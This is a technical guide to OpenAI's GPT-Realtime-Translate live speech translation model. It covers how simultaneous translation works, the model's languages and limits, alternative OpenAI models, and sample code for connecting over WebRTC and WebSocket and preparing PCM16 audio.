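# GPT-Realtime-Translate: OpenAI's Live Speech Translation Model for Developers

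## What the model is and how live speech translation works

GPT-Realtime-Translate is a speech translation model that OpenAI released on 7 May 2026. It takes in live speech in more than 70 languages and returns speech translated into one of 13, along with a running text of the translation. OpenAI sells it to developers, who build it into their products through the Realtime API, an interface for exchanging live audio with a model over a connection that stays open. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), which announced the model, also announced two other audio models: GPT-Realtime-2, a voice assistant that can reason through a request and operate other software, and GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which transcribes speech as people talk.

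GPT-Realtime-Translate can translate a support call while people are speaking. Suppose a customer calls a phone company and speaks German. The support agent, who doesn't speak German, hears English through a headset before the customer has finished the sentence. A second connection translates the agent's answer into German for the customer. Each connection is a translation session, which translates one audio stream into one target language (the language the system outputs, as opposed to the source language, which the speaker uses). OpenAI reported that Deutsche Telekom was building customer support this way when the model came out, so that callers could use whichever language they were most comfortable in.

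### Cascades and direct translation

The established way to build such a system is a cascade, a chain of three models. Speech recognition turns the German audio into German text, a translation model turns the German text into English text, and speech synthesis reads the English aloud. Companies built commercial voice assistants in much the same way. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-Realtime-2 and two new voice API models* (2026) that companies bought transcription from one supplier and synthetic speech from another, put a language model in between, and wrote their own logic for who talks when.

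The weak point is the text passed between the stages, which carries the customer's words but very little of how they were said. An angry "the bill never came" and a resigned one reach the synthesiser as the same text. Errors also carry forward, so if the recogniser writes the wrong month, the translation model has only the wrong month to work from. Each handoff adds delay too, as OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) notes about chained voice systems in general.

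Direct speech translation replaces the cascade of separate models with one model, which translates the source audio without first producing a finished source-language transcript. OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting this as the better design, but the research field has not switched to it. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that most entries in the 2026 round of IWSLT, a yearly competition in spoken-language translation, were cascades and only one was direct. A cascade gives a team a large head start because it can use strong existing recognition and translation models.

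A consecutive interpreter waits until the speaker stops and then translates the whole passage, so a call takes roughly twice as long. A simultaneous interpreter translates while the speaker is still talking. Cascades and direct models can both work either way, but simultaneous translation is much harder because the system has to start translating sentences before the speaker has finished them.

### Why a live translator has to wait

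The English sentence "I met the man who was wearing a red hat" (shortened from an example by Koshkin and colleagues) has its subject and main verb in the first two words. Japanese puts the main verb last and the description of the man before the word for "man". The translation is *watashi wa akai bōshi o kabutte ita otoko no hito ni atta*, literally "I, red hat was-wearing man, met".

After "I met the man", the translator has heard the verb but can't use it yet, because the next Japanese words have to describe the man and the speaker hasn't described him yet. The table shows this with invented but realistic timings, counted from the start of the sentence. A Japanese word can come out only after its English counterpart has ended and the Japanese words before it have come out.

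| Japanese | Meaning | English counterpart ends at | Earliest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| watashi wa | I | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| akai | red | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| bōshi o | hat | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| kabutte ita | was wearing | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| otoko no hito ni | the man | 0.9 s | 2.4 s |
| atta | met | 0.5 s | 2.4 s |

"Met" stays in memory for almost two seconds. These times are for text. A voice must also pronounce the words one after another, so the listener hears *atta* even later. The ear-voice span is the time between the speaker saying a phrase and the listener hearing its translation. Faster computing cannot reduce it to zero for a sentence like this one.

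A translator could take the risk of treating "I met the man" as complete, say it in Japanese, and mention the hat in a second sentence. That works here, but it works less well when the end of a sentence changes the meaning of its beginning. Unlike subtitles, which can be corrected on screen, speech can't be taken back once the listener has heard it.

A simultaneous translation system therefore has to decide repeatedly whether to keep listening or speak. Researchers call these options READ and WRITE. An early rule, wait-k, fixes the decisions in advance. The system takes in k words, then outputs one word for each new word that arrives. The German caller's sentence shows how this can fail. *Ich rufe an, weil ich die Rechnung vom Mai nicht bekommen habe* means "I'm calling because I did not receive the bill for May", but German puts both "not" and the verb at the end of the clause. If k is three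 and the system starts at *weil*, it can translate "because" and "I" correctly. When the next English word is due, it has heard only *weil ich die Rechnung vom*, "because I the bill for". The caller may have paid the bill, lost it or never seen it, so the system has to guess the verb. A larger k avoids the guess but delays every sentence, including the many that could have been translated sooner.

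Newer systems learn the choice from examples. One is Hikari, a small direct model that outputs text, built by Koshkin and colleagues at the Tokyo company SB Intuitions. Its workings are published, so it shows clearly how one model can handle both the words and the timing. Every 80 milliseconds, Hikari produces one token, a small unit of output that is either a piece of translation or a special WAIT token, which means "take in more audio". When the next word is uncertain, the probability of any text token falls and that of WAIT rises, so Hikari needs no separate controller. In the table above, the gap between *watashi wa* and *akai* would be about 22 WAITs in a row. On the researchers' longer version of the sentence, in which the man also carries a blue suitcase, Hikari stayed silent for nearly two seconds and then output the Japanese in a burst once "hat" arrived.

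The timing comes from the training data. The team took recorded speech, found the start and end time of each word, had a language model translate the text, and matched each translated word to its source word. They then fixed a release time for every translated word by the rule

t(y) ≥ e(x) + δ

where e(x) is the moment at which the matching source word x ends and δ is a random delay of up to 200 milliseconds, there to reduce overfitting. WAIT tokens fill the gaps. A model that learns from such examples never sees a translation that runs ahead of its evidence. It can learn the opposite fault, though. After its first training Hikari tended to produce one WAIT after another and fall behind, so the team gave it extra examples with artificially late words and scored it only on how it caught up.

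Microsoft, which also offers GPT-Realtime-Translate through its own cloud, describes it as translating live audio "without segmenting or buffering". The phrase makes sense as a contrast with pipelines that cut audio into segments and translate each one when it is complete, because translation can begin before any segment ends. But it can't be literally true, since a system has to store "met" to put it at the end of a Japanese sentence. Even Hikari, which has no separate component for cutting up audio, keeps a sliding window of the last 30 seconds. The waiting still happens, but inside the model, and its length varies with the sentence and the pair of languages.

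The newsletter post *Thinking Machines and OpenAI rewrite voice* gives a viewer's impression of the lag in a clip of OpenAI's realtime technology. A person speaks French, and the English starts a couple of seconds later and continues alongside the French. The post says the model waits for the main verb before it starts translating. OpenAI has published no such rule, and French would be a poor test of it because theverb usually comes early in a French sentence.

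### Prompted interpreters, and what a dedicated model changes

Developers were using OpenAI's models for live translation well before May 2026. They took the general voice model in the Realtime API, which responds as an assistant, and prompted it to interpret instead. OpenAI published a worked example in March 2025 in its cookbook, a collection of sample code. In the example, someone speaks English in a conference room while a participant listens in Tagalog through headphones. The speaker's web page sends the microphone audio to a separate session for each available language, and each session has its own prompt. A small server passes the translated audio to the listener's page, which receives every language at once and plays the one the listener has picked.

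The models of the time were turn-based, meaning they waited for a stretch of speech to end before replying. The speaker therefore had to pause now and then to let the translation catch up. *One way translation* (erikakettleson-openai, 2025) acknowledges this weakness and says that a talk would ideally have uninterrupted translation, like that at the United Nations. In the terms used above, the example delivered consecutive translation in short pieces.

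Turn-based models wait for silence to decide when a speaker has finished, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges that they can mistake a short pause or background noise for the end of a turn. An interpreter that works this way translates half a sentence when the speaker hesitates, and produces nothing for a long while when the speaker talks without pausing.

People used the method anyway. Twilio, a company that sells telephone services to developers, built a call-centre version, *Live Translation with OpenAI's Realtime API*, in which the assistant intercepts the caller's speech and repeats it to the agent in the agent's language. ChatGPT users had a similar feature from June 2025. Slator's *OpenAI Doubles Down on Live Speech Translation in ChatGPT* reports that they could ask the voice mode to translate and it would continue until they told it to stop.

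In the OpenAI forum thread *Seeking guidance on building a low-latency AI-powered simultaneous interpretation platform*, a developer named victor described using both kinds of model for one-way conference interpretation. He found GPT-Realtime-Translate's quality and delay excellent, but it would not accept a list of the customer's own terms. The general model gpt-realtime-2.1 handled those terms much better when they were in its prompt, but it was less fluent, often waited before speaking, paused during long stretches of speech, and generally behaved like an assistant. Victor gave no measurements, but the waiting is consistent with how general sessions work. A reply in the thread points out that they typically respond at the end of a turn, and that shortening the silence they wait for, which would reduce the delay, may make them interrupt during natural pauses.

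A translation session has no turns. In a voice-agent session, the usual kind, the model takes part in a conversation, and the application can tell it to respond. OpenAI's *Realtime translation* explains that a translation session has no such command. The application sets a target language and keeps sending audio, including silence, and the model returns translated speech as it becomes available, along with transcript deltas, which are small pieces of new text. The developer no longer has to write a prompt to keep an assistant from answering a caller's question instead of translating it. But without a prompt, the developer also has nowhere to put instructions, which is the problem victor ran into.

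The gap between the two kinds of model has since narrowed. Earlier general voice models had to wait for a turn to end, but GPT-Live, which OpenAI brought to ChatGPT in July 2026 and to developers that September, takes in and produces audio at the same time. OpenAI lists live translation among the things this makes possible.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the design

OpenAI's specification page, *gpt-realtime-translate*, describes a streaming speech-to-speech translation model. It lists a context window (the amount of material the model can draw on at once) of 16,000 tokens, a maximum output of 2,000 tokens and a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024. The model may well garble the names of products or politicians that became known after that date. Microsoft's catalogue entry, also titled *gpt-realtime-translate*, lists a context window of 128,000 tokens and a maximum output of 4,096.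 Microsoft may run the model with other settings, or the entry may be wrong. Anyone who connects to OpenAI directly should plan with the smaller numbers.

OpenAI has not published the model's size, its internal structure or how it times its speech. Its guide says translation sessions have "a different architecture" from voice-agent sessions, but compares only their connections and messages, not the neural networks. The model may work directly from sound, since the translation does not seem to depend on the source-language transcript, which is optional and, according to Microsoft, comes from a separate transcription model. However, a user in victor's thread reported that switching to a newer transcription model improved "a bit the results", without specifying whether the translation got better or only the transcript.

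OpenAI has not disclosed the training data either. Opper, a reseller, claims on its product page, *GPT Realtime Translate*, that the model learned from thousands of hours of professional interpreters' recordings, but OpenAI's announcement, guide and specification page don't mention this. Opper's page is not a careful source, since its sample code instructs the translator to be "a concise voice assistant". Such recordings are also hard to find. Koshkin and colleagues would have preferred them for Hikari, but the existing collections were few and mostly diplomatic, so they made synthetic data instead. OpenAI could afford to commission its own recordings, but it has not said that it did.

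## Checking whether the model fits the job: languages, limits and alternatives from OpenAI

Checking the listener's language is the quickest way to rule out GPT-Realtime-Translate. The model translates speech into 13 languages, seven of them European (English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish) and six Asian (Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese). This list comes from Soniox, a competitor, because OpenAI's announcement gives only the number. Soniox benefits from making the list look short, but its count matches OpenAI's.

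OpenAI's *Realtime*, the reference for every setting in the Realtime API, describes the target language as a text field and doesn't list the values it accepts, so developers should test a language in a session before building around it. Soniox gives codes such as "pt" and "zh", with no regional versions. Anyone who needs European rather than Brazilian Portuguese, or Cantonese rather than Mandarin, will have to listen to the output to learn which one the model speaks.

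OpenAI says the model accepts "70+" input languages. Soniox counts 74 and says the list comes from Whisper, OpenAI's older speech recognition model. Neither company names the languages, so a less common source language also needs testing with real recordings.

A translation session has no setting for the source language, so the model has to detect it from the audio. That suits a hotel's front desk, where nobody knows what language the next guest will speak. But a developer who knows that every caller speaks Slovak can't specify that or correct the model if it mistakes Slovak for Czech. This may reduce quality somewhat. For transcription, OpenAI advises developers to supply the language because it improves accuracy and speed.

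### Two-way conversations

The model can translate a conversation in both directions only if both languages are among its 13 target languages. Those 13 languages form 78 pairs (13 × 12 / 2), and the 74 source languages form 2,701 (74 × 73 / 2). The table breaks down the 2,701 pairs, assuming that all 13 target languages are also source languages.

| Languages in the pair | Number of pairs | What the model can translate |
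|---|---|---|
| Both among the 13 | 78 | Both directions |
| One among the 13 | 793 | One direction |
| Neither among the 13 | 1,830 | Nothing |

If a Polish customer phones a British company, the agent can hear the customer in English, but the customer can't hear the reply in Polish. If a Polish speaker calls a Ukrainian speaker, the model can't help either of them.

The imbalance matters least when the whole audience shares one widely spoken language. A newsroom, for example, can follow press conferences from much of the world in English. But a hospital with patients who speak Polish, Turkish and Arabic needs another way to translate its replies. OpenAI's own cookbook example, which has a Tagalog listener, would not work with GPT-Realtime-Translate either.

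### What the technical limits rule out

The model accepts only audio. If a customer types a message into a chat window during a call, another model has to translate it. A conference organiser also can't give this model the slides or speaker's notes that human interpreters often use to prepare.

According to OpenAI's specification, GPT-Realtime-Translate also doesn't support function calling, which voice assistants use to look something up or carry out an action through the application. The model can translate "please cancel my contract", but it can't cancel the contract or check the company's records to get the customer's name right. It doesn't support structured outputs (text in a fixed format with labelled fields) either, so an application that needs dates and amounts as data has to extract them from the transcript, perhaps with a text model.

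Companies can't fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). A hospital group with thousands of hours of interpreted consultations couldn't use them to train it. This seems unlikely to change soon, since OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning across its models. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs.

OpenAI doesn't say how many minutes of audio fit in the 16,000-token context window, or what happens to the oldest material when the window is full. The model may therefore translate a term differently at the end of a long hearing than it did at the beginning. The 2,000-token output limit is harder to interpret, because a continuous stream has no obvious point where one output ends and the next begins. Developers can find out whether either limit causes trouble by running a test as long as the real event.

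A growing service may also reach the rate limit, which OpenAI measures in minutes of audio per minute. The limit is 50 on the lowest paid tier and 850 on the highest, and free accounts have no access. A session that streams continuously uses one minute of audio per minute, so the lowest tier supports about 50 sessions at once. A two-way call needs two sessions, so the lowest tier supports about 25 simultaneous calls and the highest about 425.

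### Prompts, glossaries, voices and speaker labels

A translation session has four settings: the model, the target language, noise reduction and an optional source transcript. Noise reduction has one mode for close microphones, such as headsets, and another for distant ones, such as those in a conference room. Its strength ranges from 0 to 1. The application can change every setting except the model during the session.

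GPT-Realtime-Translate has no field for instructions or a glossary, so a company can't tell it, as it could a human interpreter, to address German customers with the formal *Sie*, leave a product name in English or pronounce the staff's surnames properly. This is a bigger problem for products released after the model's knowledge cutoff of September 2024, because the developer can't supply their names. An application can correct a known misspelling in the captions before showing them, but the listener will still hear the mistake in the audio.

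Choosing a better transcription model doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI explains that when a developer turns on the source transcript, "Translation itself still runs from the input audio stream." The forum user who saw slightly better results after switching transcription models was therefore probably seeing a better transcript, not a better translation. Some of OpenAI's transcription models accept keywords in other kinds of session, but in a translation session the model is the only transcription setting a developer can choose.

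Developers also can't choose the voice, so a company that has picked one for its phone line can't use it for translation. OpenAI tells developers to test "voice consistency", which suggests that the voice can vary.

Transcript messages include text and timing but no speaker labels, so if two people share a microphone, the output doesn't show who said what. Giving each speaker a separate session avoids this, because the application can then match each transcript to its speaker.

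Developers also cannot adjust the delay in a translation session, so a doctor's appointment and a football commentary get the same balance of speed and accuracy. Some of OpenAI's live transcription models do offer a choice between earlier text and more accurate text.

### The other ways to translate with OpenAI's models

A developer who needs one of the missing controls can use the older method, which is to prompt a general voice model to interpret in a voice-agent session. The current model for this is gpt-realtime-2.1, which OpenAI's *Changelog* dates to 6 July 2026. The entry lists improvements in recognising letters and numbers, and in handling silence, noise and interruptions. The model accepts a glossary in its prompt and can use tools. OpenAI doesn't restrict it to the 13 target languages, but a developer may struggle to find out which languages it speaks well. In the forum thread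 *Supported Languages for Speech to Speech Models*, the person answering knew of no official list and could only point to charts for speech recognition.

OpenAI's *Realtime and audio*, a guide to session types, recommends translation sessions for interpreting. A voice-agent session is less suitable because it waits for the speaker to stop before replying. With the simpler form of turn detection, the model starts to reply after half a second of silence by default. Developers can instead choose a detector that estimates whether the speaker has finished, with a maximum wait of two, four or eight seconds.

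Another default, which could do more damage, is that the session cancels the model's speech when somebody starts speaking. This suits an assistant, but in an interpreter it would cut off the translation of one sentence as soon as the speaker began the next. Setting `interrupt_response` to false prevents this.

GPT-Live-1, available to developers since 10 September 2026, doesn't have to wait for a speaker's turn to end. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, it accepts up to 16,384 tokens of instructions, which is enough for a long glossary and more than GPT-Realtime-Translate's entire context window. The application can add more instructions during the session, up to 500 tokens at a time, such as when an unannounced speaker joins a panel. When GPT-Live-1's 128,000-token context window is nearly full, the service starts a fresh voice engine with the original instructions and a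 shortened history, so a glossary in those instructions is kept.

GPT-Live-1 also lets the developer choose a voice, and OpenAI lists support for keyword biasing, which steers recognition towards particular words. But it is still an assistant that has been instructed to interpret. OpenAI warns that it may paraphrase a scripted greeting, add words or say nothing, and recommends playing a recording when the exact wording matters. The same behaviour would be a serious problem in an interpreter, for example when a customer is agreeing to a price.

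OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, a test of how a voice model handles pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and short acknowledgements. This is good evidence that GPT-Live-1 handles the flow of live speech better, but neither this test nor the others in OpenAI's launch post measures translation.

The remaining method is a cascade, in which GPT-Live-Transcribe turns the speech into text and a text model translates it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe* says developers can supply a description of the recording, keywords, the expected languages and earlier parts of the transcript. They can also adjust the delay, as OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe* notes. The text model can follow a glossary and a style guide, and it isn't limited to the 13 languages. This method gives developers the most control over wording,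 but it has the usual weaknesses of a cascade.

The cascade works best for captions. For speech, it needs a third model to read the translation aloud. OpenAI will shut down its text-to-speech models, tts-1, tts-1-hd and gpt-4o-mini-tts, on 6 January 2027, and recommends gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, a small voice-agent model, as the replacement. A team starting now should build on that model or buy text-to-speech from another provider. OpenAI will also shut down gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize, its transcription model with speaker labels, on 26 February 2027.

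A developer can choose separately for each direction of a conversation:

1. If captions are enough, and the target language is outside the 13 or the terms have to be right, use live transcription followed by text translation.
2. If the listener needs speech in a language outside the 13, try GPT-Live-1 and have native speakers check it. If the speakers are willing to pause, try gpt-realtime-2.1 as well.
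3. If the target language is among the 13 but the interpreter has to follow a glossary, use a particular voice or call tools, compare the same two models.
4. Otherwise, start with GPT-Realtime-Translate.

For the Polish customer, this means using GPT-Realtime-Translate to translate from Polish, and GPT-Live-1 or captions to translate into Polish. The additional voices OpenAI lists for GPT-Live don't include a Polish one, so the company should listen carefully to how GPT-Live-1 sounds in Polish before choosing speech over captions.

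The third step is the least certain. Victor, the conference developer, got better terminology from gpt-realtime-2.1, but the translation was less fluent. If only a few names matter, it may be better to keep the more fluent model and correct the names in the captions.

### Whether the model is here to stay

OpenAI has announced neither a successor nor a retirement date for GPT-Realtime-Translate. The model is not on OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns, whose latest notice is dated 10 November 2026. *OpenAI API models*, an independent tracker on endoflife.date, still listed it as supported later that month.

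OpenAI offers only one version of the model, and the model's name has no date. If OpenAI updates it, a developer may not be able to stay on the version that passed their tests. Microsoft gives the version as 2026-05-07, which is the launch date. It lists the model as generally available, with one supported region each in Canada, France and India.

On 26 February 2027, OpenAI will close `/v1/audio/translations`, its older interface for translating audio files, and it names the realtime translation interface as the replacement. This is one sign that OpenAI means to keep the realtime service going, though it could still put a different model behind that interface.

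OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. Its recent notice periods have been shorter than six months. It announced the end of the text-to-speech models on 1 October 2026, just over three months before the shutdown, and gave three months' notice for GPT-4o. A team that depends on GPT-Realtime-Translate should be prepared to replace it within three months. OpenAI emails active users about retirements, and applications can also check the `shutdown_date` field in the API's list of models.

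## Connecting an application and running a session

An application can connect to GPT-Realtime-Translate over WebRTC or a WebSocket. WebRTC, the browser standard for live audio and video, handles capture, transport and playback. A WebSocket is a two-way network connection over which a server sends and receives audio as data messages. OpenAI recommends WebRTC when a browser records or plays the sound, and a WebSocket when a server already has the audio, such as from a phone call or a broadcast feed.

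With WebRTC, the browser does nearly all the audio work. Over a WebSocket, the application must convert the sound to the right format, split it into pieces, send them at the right pace and play the audio that comes back. Microsoft's *Use the GPT Realtime API for speech and audio* gives a latency of about 100 milliseconds for WebRTC and 200 for a WebSocket in Microsoft's own version of the API. That difference is small next to an ear-voice span of a couple of seconds, so it shouldn't decide which connection to use.

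A web page that connects over a WebSocket has to resample the microphone audio and schedule playback itself, and mistakes in either step produce clicks and gaps. The browser's WebSocket interface also can't set the authorisation header that OpenAI's examples use.

Both methods use addresses that start with `/v1/realtime/translations`, while `/v1/realtime` is for voice-agent sessions. Older code may call `/v1/realtime/sessions` to set up a session. In June 2026 a developer reported in the forum thread *Sudden (since 06.10.2026) failure in eu.api.openai.com* (2026) that this call had started failing on OpenAI's European address with a 404 "Invalid URL" error.

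### Connecting a browser with WebRTC

The developer's main API key must stay on the developer's own server. Anyone can read the code of a web page, and whoever copies the key can use other OpenAI models at the developer's expense. The server therefore asks OpenAI for a client secret, a temporary key for translation sessions, and passes that to the page. It sends this request to `https://api.openai.com/v1/realtime/translations/client_secrets`, with the main key in the `Authorization` header:

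```json
{
  "expires_after": { "anchor": "created_at", "seconds": 60 },
  "session": {
    "model": "gpt-realtime-translate",
    "audio": { "output": { "language": "de" } }
  }
}
```

The reply contains the secret, a string that starts with `ek_`. According to OpenAI's *Translations*, a secret can last from 10 seconds to 2 hours, and lasts 10 minutes by default. An expired secret can't start a new session, but sessions already running can continue. One secret can start several sessions before it expires, so a short lifetime limits the damage if somebody copies it. For a page that connects immediately, 60 seconds is enough.

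The page should request the secret when the user clicks "start", rather than when the page loads. Requesting it on page load works in testing, because developers click immediately, but with the default lifetime the connection fails for a user who reads the page for 15 minutes first. The server should also check who is requesting the secret. OpenAI's sample code gives one to anyone who calls the server's `/session` address, so on a public website strangers could run sessions at the owner's expense, and the owner would first learn of it from the bill.

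The browser and OpenAI then have to agree on how to exchange audio. The browser writes an offer, a block of text in a format called SDP that lists the audio formats and connection details it can use. OpenAI replies with an answer in the same format. The page runs this code after it has obtained the secret:

```javascript
const pc = new RTCPeerConnection();
const mic = await navigator.mediaDevices.getUserMedia({ audio: true });
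pc.addTrack(mic.getAudioTracks()[0], mic);
pc.ontrack = (e) => { player.srcObject = e.streams[0]; };

const channel = pc.createDataChannel("oai-events");
channel.onmessage = (m) => handle(JSON.parse(m.data));

await pc.setLocalDescription();          // writes the offer
const url = "https://api.openai.com/v1/realtime/translations/calls";
const reply = await fetch(url, {
  method: "POST",
  body: pc.localDescription.sdp,
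  headers: {
    "Content-Type": "application/sdp",
    Authorization: "Bearer " + secret
  }
});
const text = await reply.text();
if (!reply.ok) throw new Error(text);
await pc.setRemoteDescription({ type: "answer", sdp: text });
```

The translated speech arrives as an audio track, which the page attaches to `player`, an audio element set to play automatically. The text arrives through the event channel, `oai-events`.

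If the user hears the translation but sees no captions, the page may have created the event channel after the offer, so the offer doesn't include the channel. If captions appear without sound, the browser has probably blocked audio that started without a click. Without the `reply.ok` check, the browser tries to read an error message from OpenAI as an SDP answer, so a problem such as an expired secret shows up as an invalid SDP error.

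### Opening a session over a WebSocket

A server can use the main API key directly. It sends the key in the `Authorization` header and names the model in the address:

```text
wss://api.openai.com/v1/realtime/translations?model=gpt-realtime-translate
```

OpenAI first sends a `session.created` message with the default settings. The application replies with the target language:

```json
{ "type": "session.update",
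  "session": { "audio": { "output": { "language": "en" } } } }
```

OpenAI confirms the change with a `session.updated` message. It is best to wait for this message before sending speech. OpenAI doesn't say what the default language is, so an application that starts sooner may get the first few words in the wrong language.

After that, the application sends the source audio in a stream of append messages:

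```json
{ "type": "session.input_audio_buffer.append", "audio": "...base64..." }
```

Many developers will start from code they wrote for a voice assistant. The messages do similar jobs but have different names:

| Purpose | Voice-agent session | Translation session |
|---|---|---|
| Send audio | `input_audio_buffer.append` | `session.input_audio_buffer.append` |
| Mark the end of the input | `input_audio_buffer.commit` | None |
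| Ask for a response | `response.create` | None |
| Receive speech | `response.output_audio.delta` | `session.output_audio.delta` |
| Receive the text of that speech | `response.output_audio_transcript.delta` | `session.output_transcript.delta` |
| Receive the source text | `conversation.item.input_audio_transcription.delta` | `session.input_transcript.delta` |
| Finish | Close the connection | `session.close`, then wait |

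An application that still listens for the old names appears to get no translation, even though the audio is arriving. Logging the type of every incoming message for the first few seconds quickly shows the mismatch.

The other likely leftover is a call to `response.create`, and the application should expect an `error` message in reply. OpenAI says that most errors leave the session open and recommends logging them, but its sample code for ending a session closes the connection on any error. If a developer copies that code unchanged, one stray `response.create` could end the user's call.

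### Preparing the audio

Over a WebSocket, the model accepts only 24 kHz mono PCM16 audio. PCM stores uncompressed sound as a series of measurements called samples. "24 kHz" means 24,000 samples a second, and "16" means that each sample takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes, with the lower byte first.

Raw bytes can't go into a JSON message, so the application converts them to base64, which writes every 3 bytes as 4 ordinary characters. The sizes work out as follows:

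- One second: 24,000 × 2 = 48,000 bytes
- 100 milliseconds: 48,000 × 0.1 = 4,800 bytes
- The same 100 milliseconds in base64: 4,800 × 4 / 3 = 6,400 characters

The model processes audio in frames of 200 milliseconds, which is 9,600 bytes or 12,800 characters. OpenAI recommends sending pieces of that length. If a piece is shorter, the server holds it until it has a full frame, so smaller pieces don't make the translation faster. If a piece is longer, the server splits it, but the application has already added a delay by collecting the audio before sending it. With one-second pieces, the first word in each piece waits up to a second to be sent.

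Each session sends about 64,000 characters, or roughly half a megabit, per second. A server running the 50 simultaneous sessions that the lowest paid tier allows needs about 26 megabits per second for outgoing audio alone.

OpenAI says other audio formats cause a validation error, because poorer audio noticeably harms the translation. Developers shouldn't rely on that check to find every mistake. Raw PCM has no label giving its sample rate, so the server may have no way to recognise samples recorded at another rate. Telephone audio at 8,000 samples a second would sound three times too fast, and stereo sent as mono would sound half as fast as it should. Either could come back as a nonsensical translation with no error message. A quick way to check is to save the bytes the application sends and listen to them:

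```sh
ffmpeg -f s16le -ar 24000 -ac 1 -i sent.pcm check.wav
```

Telephone systems commonly send 8,000 samples a second in a compressed format called G.711, with one byte per sample. G.711 has two versions, mu-law and A-law. Voice-agent sessions accept both, as OpenAI lists among their settings, but translation sessions have no such setting. The server has to expand each byte to a 16-bit sample and then raise the rate from 8,000 to 24,000. In Python this takes two lines for mu-law:

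```python
pcm8 = audioop.ulaw2lin(packet, 2)
pcm24, state = audioop.ratecv(pcm8, 2, 1, 8000, 24000, state)
```

Python 3.13 removed `audioop` from its standard library, so that version and later ones need the separate `audioop-lts` package. The `state` variable carries the end of one packet over to the next. Resetting it for every packet can cause a faint click each time.

A typical telephone packet holds 20 milliseconds of audio in 160 bytes. It expands to 160 samples, then to 480 samples at the higher rate of 24,000 samples a second, which take 960 bytes. Ten packets make one 200-millisecond frame. The translated speech also comes back at 24,000 samples a second, so the application must reverse these conversions before the caller can hear it.

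The conversion can't restore the high frequencies that the telephone line removed, which help distinguish sounds such as "s" and "f". A studio recording is therefore a poor test for a phone service, even if it reaches the model in the same format as phone audio.

To test with a recording, developers can convert it with a command that Microsoft provides:

```sh
ffmpeg -i input.wav -ar 24000 -ac 1 -f s16le input.pcm
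```

Microsoft's sample code then sends 100 milliseconds of audio every 50 milliseconds, twice as fast as the person spoke. This is harmless with an assistant, which waits for the whole question before answering, but it makes delay measurements meaningless with a simultaneous translator. A test of the delay should therefore send one 200-millisecond frame every 200 milliseconds.

### Reading the output

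Three kinds of message bring back the results. This Python function handles them, along with errors and the message that ends the session:

```python
def handle(event):
    kind = event["type"]
    if kind == "session.output_audio.delta":
        play_queue.put_nowait(base64.b64decode(event["delta"]))
    elif kind == "session.output_transcript.delta":
        captions.write(event["delta"])
    elif kind == "session.input_transcript.delta":
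        source_text.write(event["delta"])
    elif kind == "error":
        log.error(event["error"])
    elif kind == "session.closed":
        session_closed.set()
```

In a WebRTC session the audio track replaces the first of these, so the page needs to handle only the text.

Pieces of translated audio vary in length. A player built for pieces of exactly 9,600 bytes will cut off longer ones or leave gaps after shorter ones. The application should queue each complete piece and play them in order, because starting each one on arrival may make the speech overlap.

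Transcript deltas only add text. The application should join them exactly as they arrive, because a delta can end in the middle of a word. Adding a space between deltas will produce captions like "trans lation" and put unwanted spaces in Chinese and Japanese text.

Messages may also include `elapsed_ms`, which gives their position in the stream and helps align captions with audio. For text, it rises in steps of 200 milliseconds, and several deltas can have the same value. An application that uses it as a unique identifier will discard some deltas as duplicates and lose words from the captions.

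An application has to send audio and receive output at the same time. A loop that sends a piece of audio and then waits for a reply will stall, because the model may not produce anything until it has received several more pieces. The usual solution is to run one task for sending and another for receiving. OpenAI's guide has complete examples in Node.js and Python. Its Java examples cover only connecting, setting the language and sending audio, and the connection example closes the session as soon as its block of code ends. Java developers therefore have to write the code for receiving output and closing the session themselves.

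### Turning on noise reduction and source text

The application can request noise reduction and a source transcript with the client secret, or later in a `session.update`:

```json
{ "type": "session.update",
  "session": { "audio": { "input": {
    "noise_reduction": { "type": "far_field", "strength": 0.5 },
    "transcription": { "model": "gpt-realtime-whisper" }
  } } } }
```

`near_field` is the noise reduction mode for close microphones, and `far_field` is the mode for distant ones. When the developer first turns noise reduction on, its strength is 1, the maximum. If quiet speakers go missing from the translation, lowering the strength or turning noise reduction off with `null` may help. A clean feed from a studio or mixing desk probably doesn't need noise reduction. An update that changes the type but omits the strength keeps the old strength, which can make a comparison of the two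 modes misleading.

The `session.input_transcript.delta` event arrives only if the `transcription` setting is on. If the translation works but the source caption is empty, the developer has usually forgotten to turn that setting on.

A separate model writes the source transcript, so a correct transcript doesn't prove that the translation model recognized the speech correctly. For example, the caption might read "fifteen" while the spoken translation says "fifty". OpenAI cautions developers to treat the corresponding transcript in voice-agent sessions as a rough guide, and the same caution makes sense here.

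### Sending silence

Many audio programs save bandwidth by sending nothing while nobody is talking. This is a problem in a translation session because the model measures time by the audio it receives. If the application stops sending for three seconds, the model treats the next word as if it had immediately followed the previous one.

Suppose a caller says "I can't come on Tuesday", pauses for three seconds, and adds "Thursday is fine". If the application leaves out the pause, the model receives "I can't come on Tuesday Thursday is fine" and may attach "Thursday" to the wrong half. The model also needs incoming audio to keep translating, so if the application stops sending frames as soon as the speaker stops talking, the last words of the translation may not appear until somebody speaks again.

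Omitting pauses also affects captions, because `elapsed_ms` probably excludes the missing time. If the omitted pauses in a presentation total one minute, captions that rely on this value would be about a minute out of step with a recording of the event by the end.

In PCM16, silence is a series of zeros, so the application can send 9,600 zero bytes for every 200 milliseconds without speech. For telephone audio, it should add the zeros after converting the audio from mu-law to PCM16, because a zero byte in mu-law represents one of the loudest possible samples.

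WebRTC automatically sends the microphone's silence as long as the track stays active. A mute button should therefore set `track.enabled` to `false`, which replaces the speaker's voice with silence. Calling `track.stop()` would end the audio.

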